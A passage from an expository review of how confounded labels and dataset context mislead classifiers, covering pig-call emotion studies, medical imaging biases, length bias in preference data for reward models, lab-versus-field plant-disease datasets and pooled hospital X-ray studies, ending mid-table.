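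The German recordings include a better-controlled comparison, in which little besides the presumed emotion varied. Pigs spent ten minutes alone in an arena that they had learned to associate with either something good or something bad, and each condition supplied 119 calls. The network put both sets of calls in a single cluster, perhaps because the conditioning did not produce different emotions, as Briefer and colleagues suspect for some of the experiments. A network trained only on the German recordings also had great difficulty distinguishing the situations in which the calls were made. It classified valence with 91.9% accuracy, but it could have reached at least 79% by labeling every call negative.

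#### Later studies of pigs

Nääs, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Acoustic Encoding Distress in Pigs*, confirmed that splitting calls at random between training and testing is risky. They analysed over 2,000 recordings of 40 pigs on a Brazilian farm, at four stages of growth and under six conditions: normal, pain, hunger, thirst, cold and heat. Each pig had its own consistent voice, which makes a classifier look better than it is when the same pigs appear in training and testing. Pitch and timing changed strongly with age. On pigs absent from training, the classifier detected pain more reliably than any other condition.

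Recording each pig under several conditions is an improvement, because the classifier then can't infer the label by recognizing the pig's voice. It can still partly infer the label from age, because the procedure describes cold only for the two younger growth stages and heat only for the two older ones, and the main classifier received the growth stage as an input. The labels also still record what the researchers did, so "thirst" in an older pig means an hour without water, whether or not the pig was thirsty.

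In *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior*, Yaghoubi and Haselbeck (2026) trained a classifier on the calls that Briefer and colleagues had collected and tested it only on pigs absent from training. It correctly identified which of 17 situations a call came from in 59.4% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 39.7% when averaged with equal weight for each situation. The earlier figure of 81.5% came from a different network and 19 situations, so the new split may explain only part of the drop. Splitting by animal also doesn't test the classifier at a new site.

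As another comparison, Agrarforschung Schweiz's *Can people hear how a pig feels?* (2026) describes experiments in which 159 people each heard 25 clips from an online database without knowing the clips' origin. They chose the right situation out of 18 in 8.0% of cases, against 5.6% by chance. Their non-neutral judgements matched the positive or negative label 60.1% of the time. This agreement came mainly from clips of castration, restraint and fighting, and it disappeared once the researchers removed such extreme situations. Listeners even rated calls from a barren concrete pen slightly more positively than calls from a pen with straw.

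People may be poor judges of how pigs feel, so their disagreement with the labels doesn't prove the labels wrong. Another group of 224 listeners sorted the calls much as a neural network did, so the calls contain consistent patterns. But outside the most extreme situations, the listeners' judgements don't support interpreting those patterns as pleasure or distress.

#### Seven hoofed species

In *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations* (2025), Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer extended the approach to cows, sheep, goats, horses, Przewalski's horses, pigs and wild boars. They trained one classifier on acoustic measures from 3,181 contact calls, which animals use to keep in touch.

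The labels had more support here because earlier studies had checked the situations against the animals' posture and movement and, for the domestic species, against physiological measures. The researchers used only contact calls, which removed differences between types of call, and balanced situations of high and low arousal so that agitation would not predict valence. They also put all of each animal's calls in either the training set or the test set.

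The classifier was right in 89.5% of the 904 test calls. Because 736 of the test calls were negative, always answering "negative" would have scored 81.4%. Balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, was 83.9%, compared with 50% for always answering "negative". The real figure may be somewhat lower, because Lefèvre and colleagues chose the final split partly for the classifier's F1 score.

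A separate classifier for pigs reached 99.91% accuracy. Its calls came from an experiment that also contributed to the 2022 database. In that experiment, the positive situation was two pigs together in an enriched arena, and the negative one was a pig alone. The near-perfect accuracy could mean that pigs express valence very clearly, or that company changes the calls or the background in ways unrelated to valence. Adding species makes it less likely that the classifier has learned a peculiarity of pigs, but if positive situations usually involve company in every species, the new calls have the same confounder.

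### Medical records that reflect care

Hospital records have a similar weakness, because they depend partly on how the hospital treats its patients. But medical auditors often have another measure to compare with the label.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. So Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The paper estimated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

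Slides about the study, SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, add that the program predicted costs accurately for Black and White patients alike. The learning was therefore not at fault, and a test against recorded costs would not have revealed the bias. Suppose two equally ill patients cost $10,000 and $7,000 a year because the second has more trouble seeing a doctor. A classifier trained on more patients would predict both figures more precisely and still rank the second patient as less in need. Data from more health systems would change this only if access were more equal there. The auditors found the bias by comparing the scores with the number of active chronic conditions.

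In the other case, a treatment stands in for the disease. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube visible on X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) that most of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax showed a drain. Those patients had already been treated and were at much less risk. The classifier did far worse on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis, than it did overall.

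Suppose 80% of the positive X-rays show a drain, and a classifier detects 95% of these but only 50% of those without one. It would detect 86% overall, which seems adequate, but it would miss half of the untreated patients.

Whether the label is wrong depends on its purpose. It may be mostly right as a record of who has or had a collapsed lung, in which case the drain is an ordinary spurious feature. But it is confounded as a guide to who needs urgent attention, because treated patients get the same label as untreated ones. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in one large public collection came from radiologists' written reports and were not checked against each image, and that some images labeled positive were taken after treatment.

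Other researchers have since found the same reliance on drains in more than one collection of X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a classifier's confidence in pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was consistently higher when a drain was present, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had the condition. Merging collections is unlikely to remove the association, because drains are a common treatment for pneumothorax wherever the X-rays were taken.

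### Length in human preference judgements

Labels can also depend on the context even when people judge each item individually. Developers of language models collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, annotators may unconsciously take a longer answer to be better or more complete. When they do, the preference they record is partly a measure of length.

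*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied surface features of this kind one at a time and compared reward models' preferences with people's. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons. The study traced the biases to the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training a language model on human preferences greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

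It is harder to say how much of the preference for length is an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) rebalances the data by sampling comparisons so that the longer answer wins less often, and combines this with a penalty on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that balancing the data by length weakens the link between length and reward, but also lowers overall accuracy and more than doubles the failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer answer. Balancing treats all of the correlation as spurious, so it also removes some of the legitimate preference for longer answers.

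*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem with a measure that doesn't depend on taste. It uses grade-school mathematics questions, whose answers can be long or short and still be correct, so any difference in reward between a short correct answer and a long correct one must come from style. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, favoured the long answers, while some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and penalised them.

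These experiments changed the composition of the data, the training objective or the test, but not the number of judgements, so they don't show whether more preference data alone reduces the bias. The bedside example suggests that it would not if the new annotators had the same habit. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of scaling up preference models, describes how a model that rewards brevity scores poorly when the test judgements favour verbose answers, even if it is better in other respects. An improvement from more data could therefore look like a decline.

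### Repairing the labels

The most direct repair is to measure the target independently, and a few measurements can be enough to find the fault. If a reliable blood test showed which bedside patients were ill, testing 100 of them would give an estimate of about 50% healthy, with a standard error of five points, whereas the recorded labels list none as healthy. Collecting more recorded labels, however many, would not reveal this discrepancy.

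Once the faulty context is known, removing data can work better than adding it. After the 400 bedside scans are removed, a classifier trained on the other 600 learns to rely on the lesion, which gives the right answer for every patient, provided that lesions look the same on bedside scans. Training on all 1,000 scans gives 80% accuracy, and adding a million more from the same hospital would not change that.

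An audit's new measure must be independent of the context that the original labels recorded. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* repeated its main test on X-rays where a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. The outlines confirm that the condition is visible in the image, which labels taken from reports do not. But they don't separate treated from untreated patients, so someone would still have to record which patients had chest drains.

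Measuring the same target in several contexts can also help. Suppose a second hospital records its bedside patients correctly. If it supplies more than half of the healthy bedside scans, most of those scans have the right label, and the best single rule relies on the lesion. The additional source corrects the fault only because the second hospital records the disease differently. As with any merged data, a classifier that can recognise the hospitals may instead learn a separate rule for each.

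For pig calls, researchers can vary the presumed emotion while keeping the surroundings the same. The Czech team came close to this by giving half of its piglets a sham castration before the real one. The sham involved the same handling but only the blunt side of the scalpel. Briefer and colleagues labelled both procedures negative, so their valence labels don't distinguish between them. A classifier trained to tell the two apart would have to rely on something other than the handling, although the order of the procedures could still affect the calls.

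Even this comparison would detect only the effect of an incision, not how a pig feels more generally. Agrarforschung Schweiz recommends validating any acoustic measure of welfare against independent evidence, and combining sound with information on behaviour, health, physiology and barn conditions. It describes detecting acute problems, such as a piglet trapped beneath the sow, as the most promising use. A farmer can check an alarm of this kind by looking in the pen, and each check gives a label that does not depend on an assumption about the situation.

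## Studies that mix laboratory and field data

Disease labels for leaves are easier to check than labels for animal calls, because a plant pathologist can examine the leaf. Crop-disease recognition is a good test of whether data from a new setting corrects a classifier, because researchers have photographed the same diseases both on leaves laid on plain sheets and on growing plants. They have trained networks on one kind of image, on both together, and on one after the other.

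### PlantVillage and PlantDoc

Most of this work starts from PlantVillage, a public collection of about 54,300 leaf images in 38 classes, each showing one of 14 crops, either healthy or with a particular disease. The photographers picked the leaves, laid them on grey or black sheets and used a single digital camera. Researchers call these laboratory images, although Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, notes that the photographers worked outdoors, in sun or under cloud. According to *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition*, they typically took several pictures of each leaf while turning it.

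Field images show leaves on the plant, often with soil, shadows, fruit and other leaves. Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the best-known field collection, *PlantDoc*, by downloading about 20,900 images from web searches and keeping 2,598, in 27 classes from 13 crops. They sorted the images using published descriptions of each disease, but they were not plant pathologists and warn that some labels may be wrong. They also cut out the individual leaves to make a second version with 9,216 images.

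### A fall from 99% to 31%

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained standard image networks on PlantVillage. The best network classified 99.35% of the leaves in a random test split correctly. The researchers then collected 121 images of the same classes through web searches. A network trained on leaves with the backgrounds removed classified 31.4% of these correctly (38 images), compared with 2.6% for random guessing. With so few images, the standard error is about four points. Supplying the crop species raised accuracy to 47.9%, but it also made guessing easier. For crops with at least three classes, the network's accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 20% for guessing.

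A network trained on a fifth of PlantVillage's laboratory images reached 98.2% on the laboratory test, and one trained on four fifths reached 99.3%, so adding more of these images barely helped on that test. Mohanty and colleagues nevertheless concluded that more data, and more variable data, would be enough on their own to raise accuracy substantially under new conditions. They reported accuracy on web images for only one network, so their experiments don't show how that accuracy depends on the amount or variety of training data.

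Noyan also considered the explanation that photographers took pictures differently for different classes. To test this, Noyan reduced every PlantVillage image to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the edges. These pixels show the background sheet and contain no information about disease. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still classified 49.0% of test images correctly. The same procedure on handwritten digits, which all have the same background, gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

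The largest class, oranges with greening disease, makes up 10.1% of the collection, so always giving that answer would score 10.1%. This is a better baseline for the 49.0% than Noyan's 2.6%, the score for guessing among 38 equally common classes. The random split could also place two photographs of the same leaf in training and test, and part of the 49.0% may come from matching them. Even with these allowances, pixels without any trace of disease predict the class much better than they should.

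The experiment proves that the cue exists, but not that disease classifiers use it. Removing the backgrounds from PlantVillage images lowered the accuracy of Mohanty and colleagues' best network by only 0.1 points. Their 31.4% also came from a network trained on images without backgrounds, so it could not have relied on them, although any background in the web images may have confused it. The sheet therefore can't fully explain the fall in accuracy, just as the background didn't fully explain it for the camera traps.

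Noyan argues that lighting and camera settings leave traces on the leaf too, so cutting it out does not remove the problem. The evidence for this is weaker. Using a single number for the blur of each image, a random forest scored 11.7% on whole images, 10.0% on leaves alone and 10.8% on backgrounds alone. Always naming the largest class would do about as well. (A forest trained on an uninformative number would tend to guess each class as often as it occurs, which would score about 5%, so blur probably carries some information.)

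### Training in one setting and testing in the other

In *Fine-Grained Image Classification for Crop Disease Based on Attention Mechanism*, Yang, He and colleagues (2020) combined 52,629 PlantVillage images with 5,571 field images that users had uploaded to agricultural websites. Their best model was NASNetLarge, an image network, with an added component that gives more weight to informative parts of the image. They trained it on each kind of image and tested it on the other.

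| Study | Training images | Test images | Classes | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mohanty and colleagues | Laboratory | Web | 38 | 31.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | Laboratory | Field, cropped to one leaf | 27 | 39.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Laboratory | Field | 37 | 38.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Field | Laboratory | 37 | 66.9% |

Training on field images gave accuracy 28 percentage points higher than training on laboratory images, with only about a ninth as many images. The two test sets differ in difficulty, so this result does not establish that one field image is as useful for training as many laboratory images.

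Laboratory images are easier to classify than field images, even when a network is trained and tested in the same setting. Fenu and Malloci (2022), in *Evaluating Impacts between Laboratory and Field-Collected Datasets for Plant Disease Classification*, trained networks separately on laboratory and field collections of the same crops and diseases, with similar numbers of images. MobileNetV2, their best network on field images, scored 99.3% on laboratory images of coffee leaves and 87.0% on field images. For apples, the scores were 99.4% and 87.3%.

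The mix of classes also makes the laboratory test easier than the field test. Five crops, including oranges and soybeans, have only one class in the collection, so a classifier that recognises the crop also gets the class right. By Yang and colleagues' counts, these crops make up 27% of the laboratory images but only 14% of the field images.

The remaining difference may come from the variety of the training images. Field images vary in background, lighting and leaf position, so a single leaf on a grey sheet is not far outside the range of what a network trained on them has processed. A network trained on PlantVillage has had no images of a diseased leaf among healthy ones. But no study has compared field-to-laboratory and laboratory-to-field transfer with difficulty and class mix matched, so the size of this effect is unknown.

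The variety of the field images did not make the network trained on them reliable either. It misclassified a third of the laboratory images, whereas networks trained on other laboratory images classify over 99% correctly.

### What mixed training added

Singh and colleagues tested what laboratory images add when field images are also available. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on PlantVillage, on cropped leaves from PlantDoc, or on PlantVillage and then PlantDoc. They tested all the networks on cropped PlantDoc leaves.

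| Network | PlantVillage only | PlantDoc only | PlantVillage, then PlantDoc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 19.7% | 44.5% | 60.4% |
| InceptionV3 | 30.8% | 46.7% | 62.1% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 39.9% | 49.0% | 70.5% |

Training on about 7,400 field leaves helped more than training on 54,000 laboratory leaves, but training on the laboratory leaves first and the field leaves afterwards added another 15 to 21 points. The networks presumably learned what the diseases look like from PlantVillage, then learned from PlantDoc to recognise those symptoms in blurred, partly shaded leaves. The order may matter because the last stage of training used only field images, which could weaken any rule that worked only for leaves photographed on plain sheets.

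These gains apply to new images from the same web searches. The combined networks were never tested on a field collection that had contributed nothing to training. If the researchers split the data by leaf, one leaf from a photograph could also have been in the training set and another in the test set.

VGG16 correctly classified 15.1% of whole photographs after training on PlantVillage, 13.7% after PlantDoc and 29.7% after both. The combination again did best, but the network still misclassified about 70% of the photographs, too many to be of much use to a farmer. Singh and colleagues shrank every image to 100 by 100 pixels, which would leave few pixels for a spot on one leaf among many.

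Singh and colleagues also trained networks to find the leaves in a photograph. One network had a detection score of 32.8 out of 100 when its earlier training used only the COCO benchmark, but 22.4 when PlantVillage was added to that training. PlantVillage's laboratory images show one leaf filling the frame against a plain sheet, so they don't teach a network to separate leaves from their surroundings.

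Yang and colleagues combined their laboratory and field images and split them at random into training and test sets. The network scored 95.62% on the test set, about 9.6% of which would be field images. Even if it classified every laboratory image correctly, it must have classified at least 54% of the field images correctly. That is about 16 points higher than with training on laboratory images alone, so mixing did help with field images from those websites. However, a farmer would need to know the accuracy on field images, which could be anywhere from 54% to 100% given the overall score.

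The researchers caution that their result may be biased because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. In preliminary trials with limited data, accuracy fell to 25–35% on images that differed from those in training.

### Removing the background

If a classifier relies on the background of an image, removing the background might work as well as collecting images with more varied backgrounds. Ahmad, Gamal and Saraswat (2023) compared these approaches on maize in *Toward Generalization of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Identification*. They used five collections: PlantVillage, PlantDoc, Digipathos, a set of northern leaf blight images, and CD&S, which they photographed in the field. They trained five standard networks on different combinations of these and tested them on images from other collections, and DenseNet169 did best.

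Combining PlantVillage with field images from either PlantDoc or CD&S gave accuracies between 77.50% and 80.33%. The highest accuracy, 81.60%, came from CD&S alone with the backgrounds removed. The images in that experiment had a fourth channel, besides red, green and blue, that recorded transparency.

A single field collection with its backgrounds removed did about as well as a mixture of laboratory and field images. The 1.3-point difference is too small to rank the methods. They differ in both their training collections and their treatment of the background, and each combination of training collections leaves different ones for testing. Maize has only a few classes, so these accuracies can't be compared with the 31% to 40% for 27 or more classes.

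Fenu and Malloci found the opposite effect when they preprocessed field images.

| Network | Without preprocessing | With preprocessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetB0 | 82.9% | 71.3% |
| InceptionV2 | 85.4% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.0% | 73.3% |

The scores without preprocessing are the same as those for RoCoLe, a collection of coffee leaves photographed in the field. The study was designed to analyse the effect of background removal. The networks only had to tell healthy leaves from leaves with rust, so guessing would score 50%.

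The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differ. Ahmad and colleagues tested on other collections, where the backgrounds from the training images no longer predict the disease. Fenu and Malloci's comparison appears to stay within one collection. If leaves with rust in that collection tended to come from certain plants or certain times of day, the background would predict the label just as well in the test images as in the training images. Removing it would then lower the score because the classifier could no longer use it as a shortcut, and the loss of 12 to 14 points could be compatible with better performance on another farm.

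Poor segmentation could also explain the result. Separating a leaf from other leaves of the same colour is difficult, and a program that cuts away diseased edges or leaves ragged outlines removes core features along with the background. PlantVillage leaves are easy to cut out because they lie on plain sheets, and removing their backgrounds barely reduced performance. Testing both versions of the coffee networks on a second field collection would show which explanation is right.

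### When the setting predicts the disease

Adding field images helps only if it weakens the link between the setting and the class. Suppose a collection of 2,000 leaf images is divided as follows.

| | Laboratory | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased | 900 | 100 |
| Healthy | 100 | 900 |

A rule that calls every laboratory image diseased and every field image healthy is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 leaves. It would also score 90% on a random test split, although it detects no diseased leaf in the field. Reporting accuracy separately for the field images would not reveal this failure, because 900 of those 1,000 leaves are healthy and the rule scores 90% on them too. Worst-group accuracy is zero, which does reveal it.

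As in the two-cue example, this rule is better for the training data only if the symptoms identify the disease in fewer than 90% of images, which is likely when the symptoms are at an early stage.

The effect of more data depends on which cells it fills.

| Change to the collection | Images afterwards | Accuracy of the rule that uses only the setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,000 | 90% |
| Double every cell | 4,000 | 90% |
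| Add 1,000 diseased laboratory leaves | 3,000 | 93% |
| Fill every cell to 900 | 3,600 | 50% |
| Cut every cell to 100 | 400 | 50% |

Doubling the collection does not weaken the shortcut, and adding diseased leaves from more laboratories strengthens it. Including equal numbers of diseased and healthy leaves from both the laboratory and the field removes it. Discarding images until these four groups are equal also removes it, but leaves few examples from which to learn the symptoms.

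The cells do not have to be equal, as long as the share of diseased leaves is the same in both settings. If people will use the classifier only in the field, adding 800 diseased field leaves is enough in principle, because the setting then does not help classify field images. But this removes only the setting as a cue. If all 800 leaves came from a single farm, the classifier could learn to treat that farm's soil as a sign of disease.

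Real collections have milder versions of this imbalance. In the merged collection of Yang and colleagues, the share of field images ranges from 2% for soybeans to 49% for healthy potatoes. Among the potato images, 152 of the 2,152 laboratory images (7%) show healthy leaves, compared with 148 of the 548 field images (27%). Pooling the two sources therefore confounds health with setting, because the odds that a potato leaf is healthy, based on setting alone, are about five times as high for a field image as for a laboratory image.

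Yang and colleagues also found a sign that their network used the context. Some images labelled as tomato late blight contained no leaf, and the network classified them as healthy maize. The researchers inferred that it did so because the maize images show similar soil, with slender leaves that take up little of the picture.

The imbalance was more extreme in a collection that Konstantinos Ferentinos assembled in 2018 by extending PlantVillage to 58 classes. Noyan points out that 28 classes had only laboratory images, 18 had only field images, and 12 had both. A network trained on this collection scored 99.53%. Noyan argues that such a network can easily tell laboratory classes from field classes by the setting.

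Recognising the setting is not enough to produce that score, because it rules out only 28 of the 58 classes for a field image, leaving 30, and 18 for a laboratory image, leaving 40. It can still do a great deal of harm in use. The training data contain no field images for 28 classes, so a network could learn never to predict those classes in the field. Only the 12 classes with both kinds of image satisfy overlap and could show whether the network recognises a disease in either setting.

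### How random splits hide the problem

Later studies have merged more collections, usually without holding one out for testing. In *Mobile-Friendly Deep Learning for Plant Disease Detection*, Kumar, Monga and colleagues (2025) combined PlantVillage, PlantDoc and PlantWild, a newer field collection with 89 classes. The merged dataset had 76,730 images in 101 classes, and the best network scored 94.7%. They report that 37% of the images came from the laboratory and 67% from the field. Those shares add up to 104%, so at least one is wrong, and the real balance of laboratory and field images is unclear.

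The accuracies by class suggest a difference between laboratory and field images that the average doesn't show. Four of the five best classes, such as maize without disease (99.9%) and tomato mosaic virus (99.8%), are also in PlantVillage. The three weakest diseases that Kumar and colleagues discuss, with accuracies between 73% and 78%, affect aubergine, cauliflower and cabbage, which PlantVillage does not include. One carrot disease is an exception, since it reached 99.6% although PlantVillage does not include carrots either. Separate scores for laboratory and field images of the same disease would show whether the difference is real.

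Adding altered copies before splitting the data raises the score further. Kumar and colleagues enlarged the smaller classes with up to four altered copies of each original, then split the balanced collection 80:20 into training and test parts. If an original has four copies and one of the five images lands in the test part, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training part is 99.8%. For these classes, the test largely measures whether the network recognises a photograph after a rotation or a change in brightness.

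Such copies also make it hard to judge how large a collection is. *Image Dataset on Chili Leaf Diseases in the Krishna River Basin* grew from 1,856 photographs to 12,000 images through rotation, flipping, zooming and changes in brightness. None of the added images comes from a new leaf, farm or camera.

Random or proportional splits of merged collections remain common in 2026. *XMACNet* (2026) used 12,000 field and laboratory images of chilli leaves, added 6,000 synthetic ones, and split the total 80:10:10 with the same mix of classes in each part. Astuti, Widowati and Sugiharto (2026), in *Convolutional Neural Network for Chili Plant Disease Classification*, split 2,690 images from two public repositories and one field source in the same ratio. Such splits put every source in both the training and test sets, so any link between source and disease helps the classifier on both.

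Mixing two sources in nearly equal numbers does not prevent links between an image's source and its label. The dataset for *LDL-MobileNetV3S*, a small network for potato diseases, combines 2,400 public images, mostly from PlantVillage, with 2,348 photographs from an experimental farm in Inner Mongolia. It covers four diseases, but PlantVillage contains only two potato diseases, early and late blight. Images of the other two must come from elsewhere, so a classifier can rule those diseases out from a PlantVillage background alone.

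### Splitting by village

*Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection* (2026) uses a better design, in which each part of the data comes from a different village. The images show healthy chilli leaves and leaves with early or severe symptoms of leaf curl virus, from small farms around Coimbatore, in southern India.

| Use | Village | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
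| Training | Arasampalayam | 17,655 |
| Validation | Vadasithur | 2,207 |
| First test | Myleripalayam | 2,207 |
| Second test | Kuladupalayam and Andipalayam | 760 |

The photographers used three other phones for the second test, and all the study's results come from those photographs. Recognising one farm's soil or one phone's colours would not help a classifier on this test, though either cue could raise its score on a random split of the same photographs.

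This design can detect a shortcut but can't prevent the classifier from learning one, because all the training images come from a single village and so don't show which cues change between villages. The test also covers only one district, one crop and one disease. It would miss a cue that predicts severity in every village, such as a habit of photographing badly curled leaves from closer up. The second test set is small, so its estimate for any one class will be less precise than one from a random split of the full collection, but testing at new sites is worth the loss of precision.

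### Vision transformers and zero-shot models

Newer networks do better on field images, even when they are trained without any. Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, trained seven networks on the 2,152 PlantVillage images of potato leaves, which are healthy or have early or late blight. They then tested the networks on 945 field images from a farming app, Africa, Peru and the internet. Three of the networks were convolutional, an older type that builds up its analysis from small neighbouring regions. Four were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and can relate distant patches to each other.

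The researchers also tested two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They gave each version six written descriptions of each class, such as brown spots with yellow halos for early blight, and it assigned each photograph to the class whose descriptions matched best. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled photographs of leaves.

| Model | Training on PlantVillage | F1 score on field images |
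| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | Yes | 30.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (convolutional) | Yes | 33.7% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | Yes | 35.2% |
| Swin-S (transformer) | Yes | 52.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Yes | 61.4% |
| CLIP, with ViT-B/16 | None | 66.3% |

CLIP has the highest F1 score, which weights the three classes equally, but ViT-B/16 has the highest AUC (0.87–0.89, against 0.80 for CLIP) and the highest correlation between predicted and true classes (0.59, against 0.49). The higher AUC with a lower F1 score suggests that the trained ViT-B/16 ranks the leaves better than CLIP but draws the boundaries between classes in the wrong places.

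One possible reason is the difference in class frequencies. Only 7% of the training images show healthy leaves, compared with 28% of the field images, so a network trained on PlantVillage will tend to classify too few leaves as healthy. CLIP was not trained with those frequencies. Part of the gap between laboratory and field is therefore label shift, which better images of the same leaves would not fix.

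Benabbas and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to their use of the whole image. The results only partly support this, because Swin-T is also a transformer and did little better than the convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and EfficientNet-B0 only about 5 million, so size could explain some of the difference. The convolutional networks were also unstable. EfficientNet-B0's score ranged from 14% to 48% across five rounds of training on different parts of the same collection. This spread suggests that several rules fit PlantVillage about equally well, and that which one a network learns depends on small changes in the training set.

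Results on more classes show a similar improvement and a similar remaining gap. *GreenAid* (Talaat, Tawfik and Shaban, 2026) reports that one combination of networks scored 99.69% on PlantVillage, 83% on FieldPlant and 60% on PlantDoc. An ordinary vision transformer trained on PlantVillage reached 48% on PlantDoc, and a version with several specialised parts reached 68%. Talaat, Tawfik and Shaban's own system scored 98.74% on PlantVillage, and they acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test it on another collection.

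More varied sources can also help if the classifier receives a few examples from the field. In *From laboratory to field*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024) assembled a field collection of nine crops and 43 categories from their own photographs, the internet and public datasets. They trained models on other collections, including PlantVillage and images of insect pests, flowers, birds and cars, then supplied one or five labelled field images of each class to be recognised. After training on the pests, which mostly appear on leaves and stems outdoors, their best model correctly classified 64% of field images with one example per class and 80% with five. Each task involved a limited number of classes, so these scores are not comparable with accuracy on all 43.

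Accuracy improved as the training collection became more similar to the field images. Training on several collections instead of one helped most when none of them closely matched the field images. Adding a few labelled field leaves still raised accuracy by 16 points.

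## Studies of data pooled from several hospitals

Most of the crop studies that merged collections tested the classifier only on sources that had also supplied training images. Hospital studies more often keep one source out of training and test on it. They also record where each scan came from, so researchers can compare the effect of pooling at the hospitals that supplied the data with its effect at a new hospital.

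### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, built the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's patient care network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. The table gives the AUC on each test set.

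| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai merged | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network did much better than either single-hospital network on the merged test set, but within NIH or Mount Sinai it was no better at telling diseased patients from healthy ones than a network trained at that hospital alone. The gain came from comparing patients from different hospitals. In nearly three quarters of the diseased–healthy pairs in the merged test set, the diseased patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH, so ranking X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The figures in the table imply that the pooled network ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

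Zech and colleagues emphasise the fall in AUC from 0.931 on the merged test set to 0.815 in Indiana. The difference in disease rates inflates the 0.931, so the fall doesn't show that pooling did harm. The Indiana column gives a fairer comparison, and there the pooled network has the highest AUC. That improvement is uncertain, though, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the pooled network's 95% interval (0.745 to 0.885) overlaps those of both other networks. It is clearer that a developer who relied on the merged test set would have overestimated the AUC at a new hospital by about 0.12.

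Part of the difference in disease rates came from the labels. A program labeled the Mount Sinai X-rays based on radiologists' reports, and it counted an X-ray as positive when the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two collections used stricter rules. The patients also differed. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

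A network trained to identify the source hospital did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal token in the corner of the image was a strong cue, but cropping it out would not have hidden the source. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

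They found the same problem within Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had an inverted colour scheme. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Data from a single hospital can therefore be pooled from different departments, with the department as the confounder.

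### Varying only the difference in disease rates

The three hospitals differ in many ways besides their disease rates. To isolate the effect of those rates, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on merged test set | AUC in Indiana |
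| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

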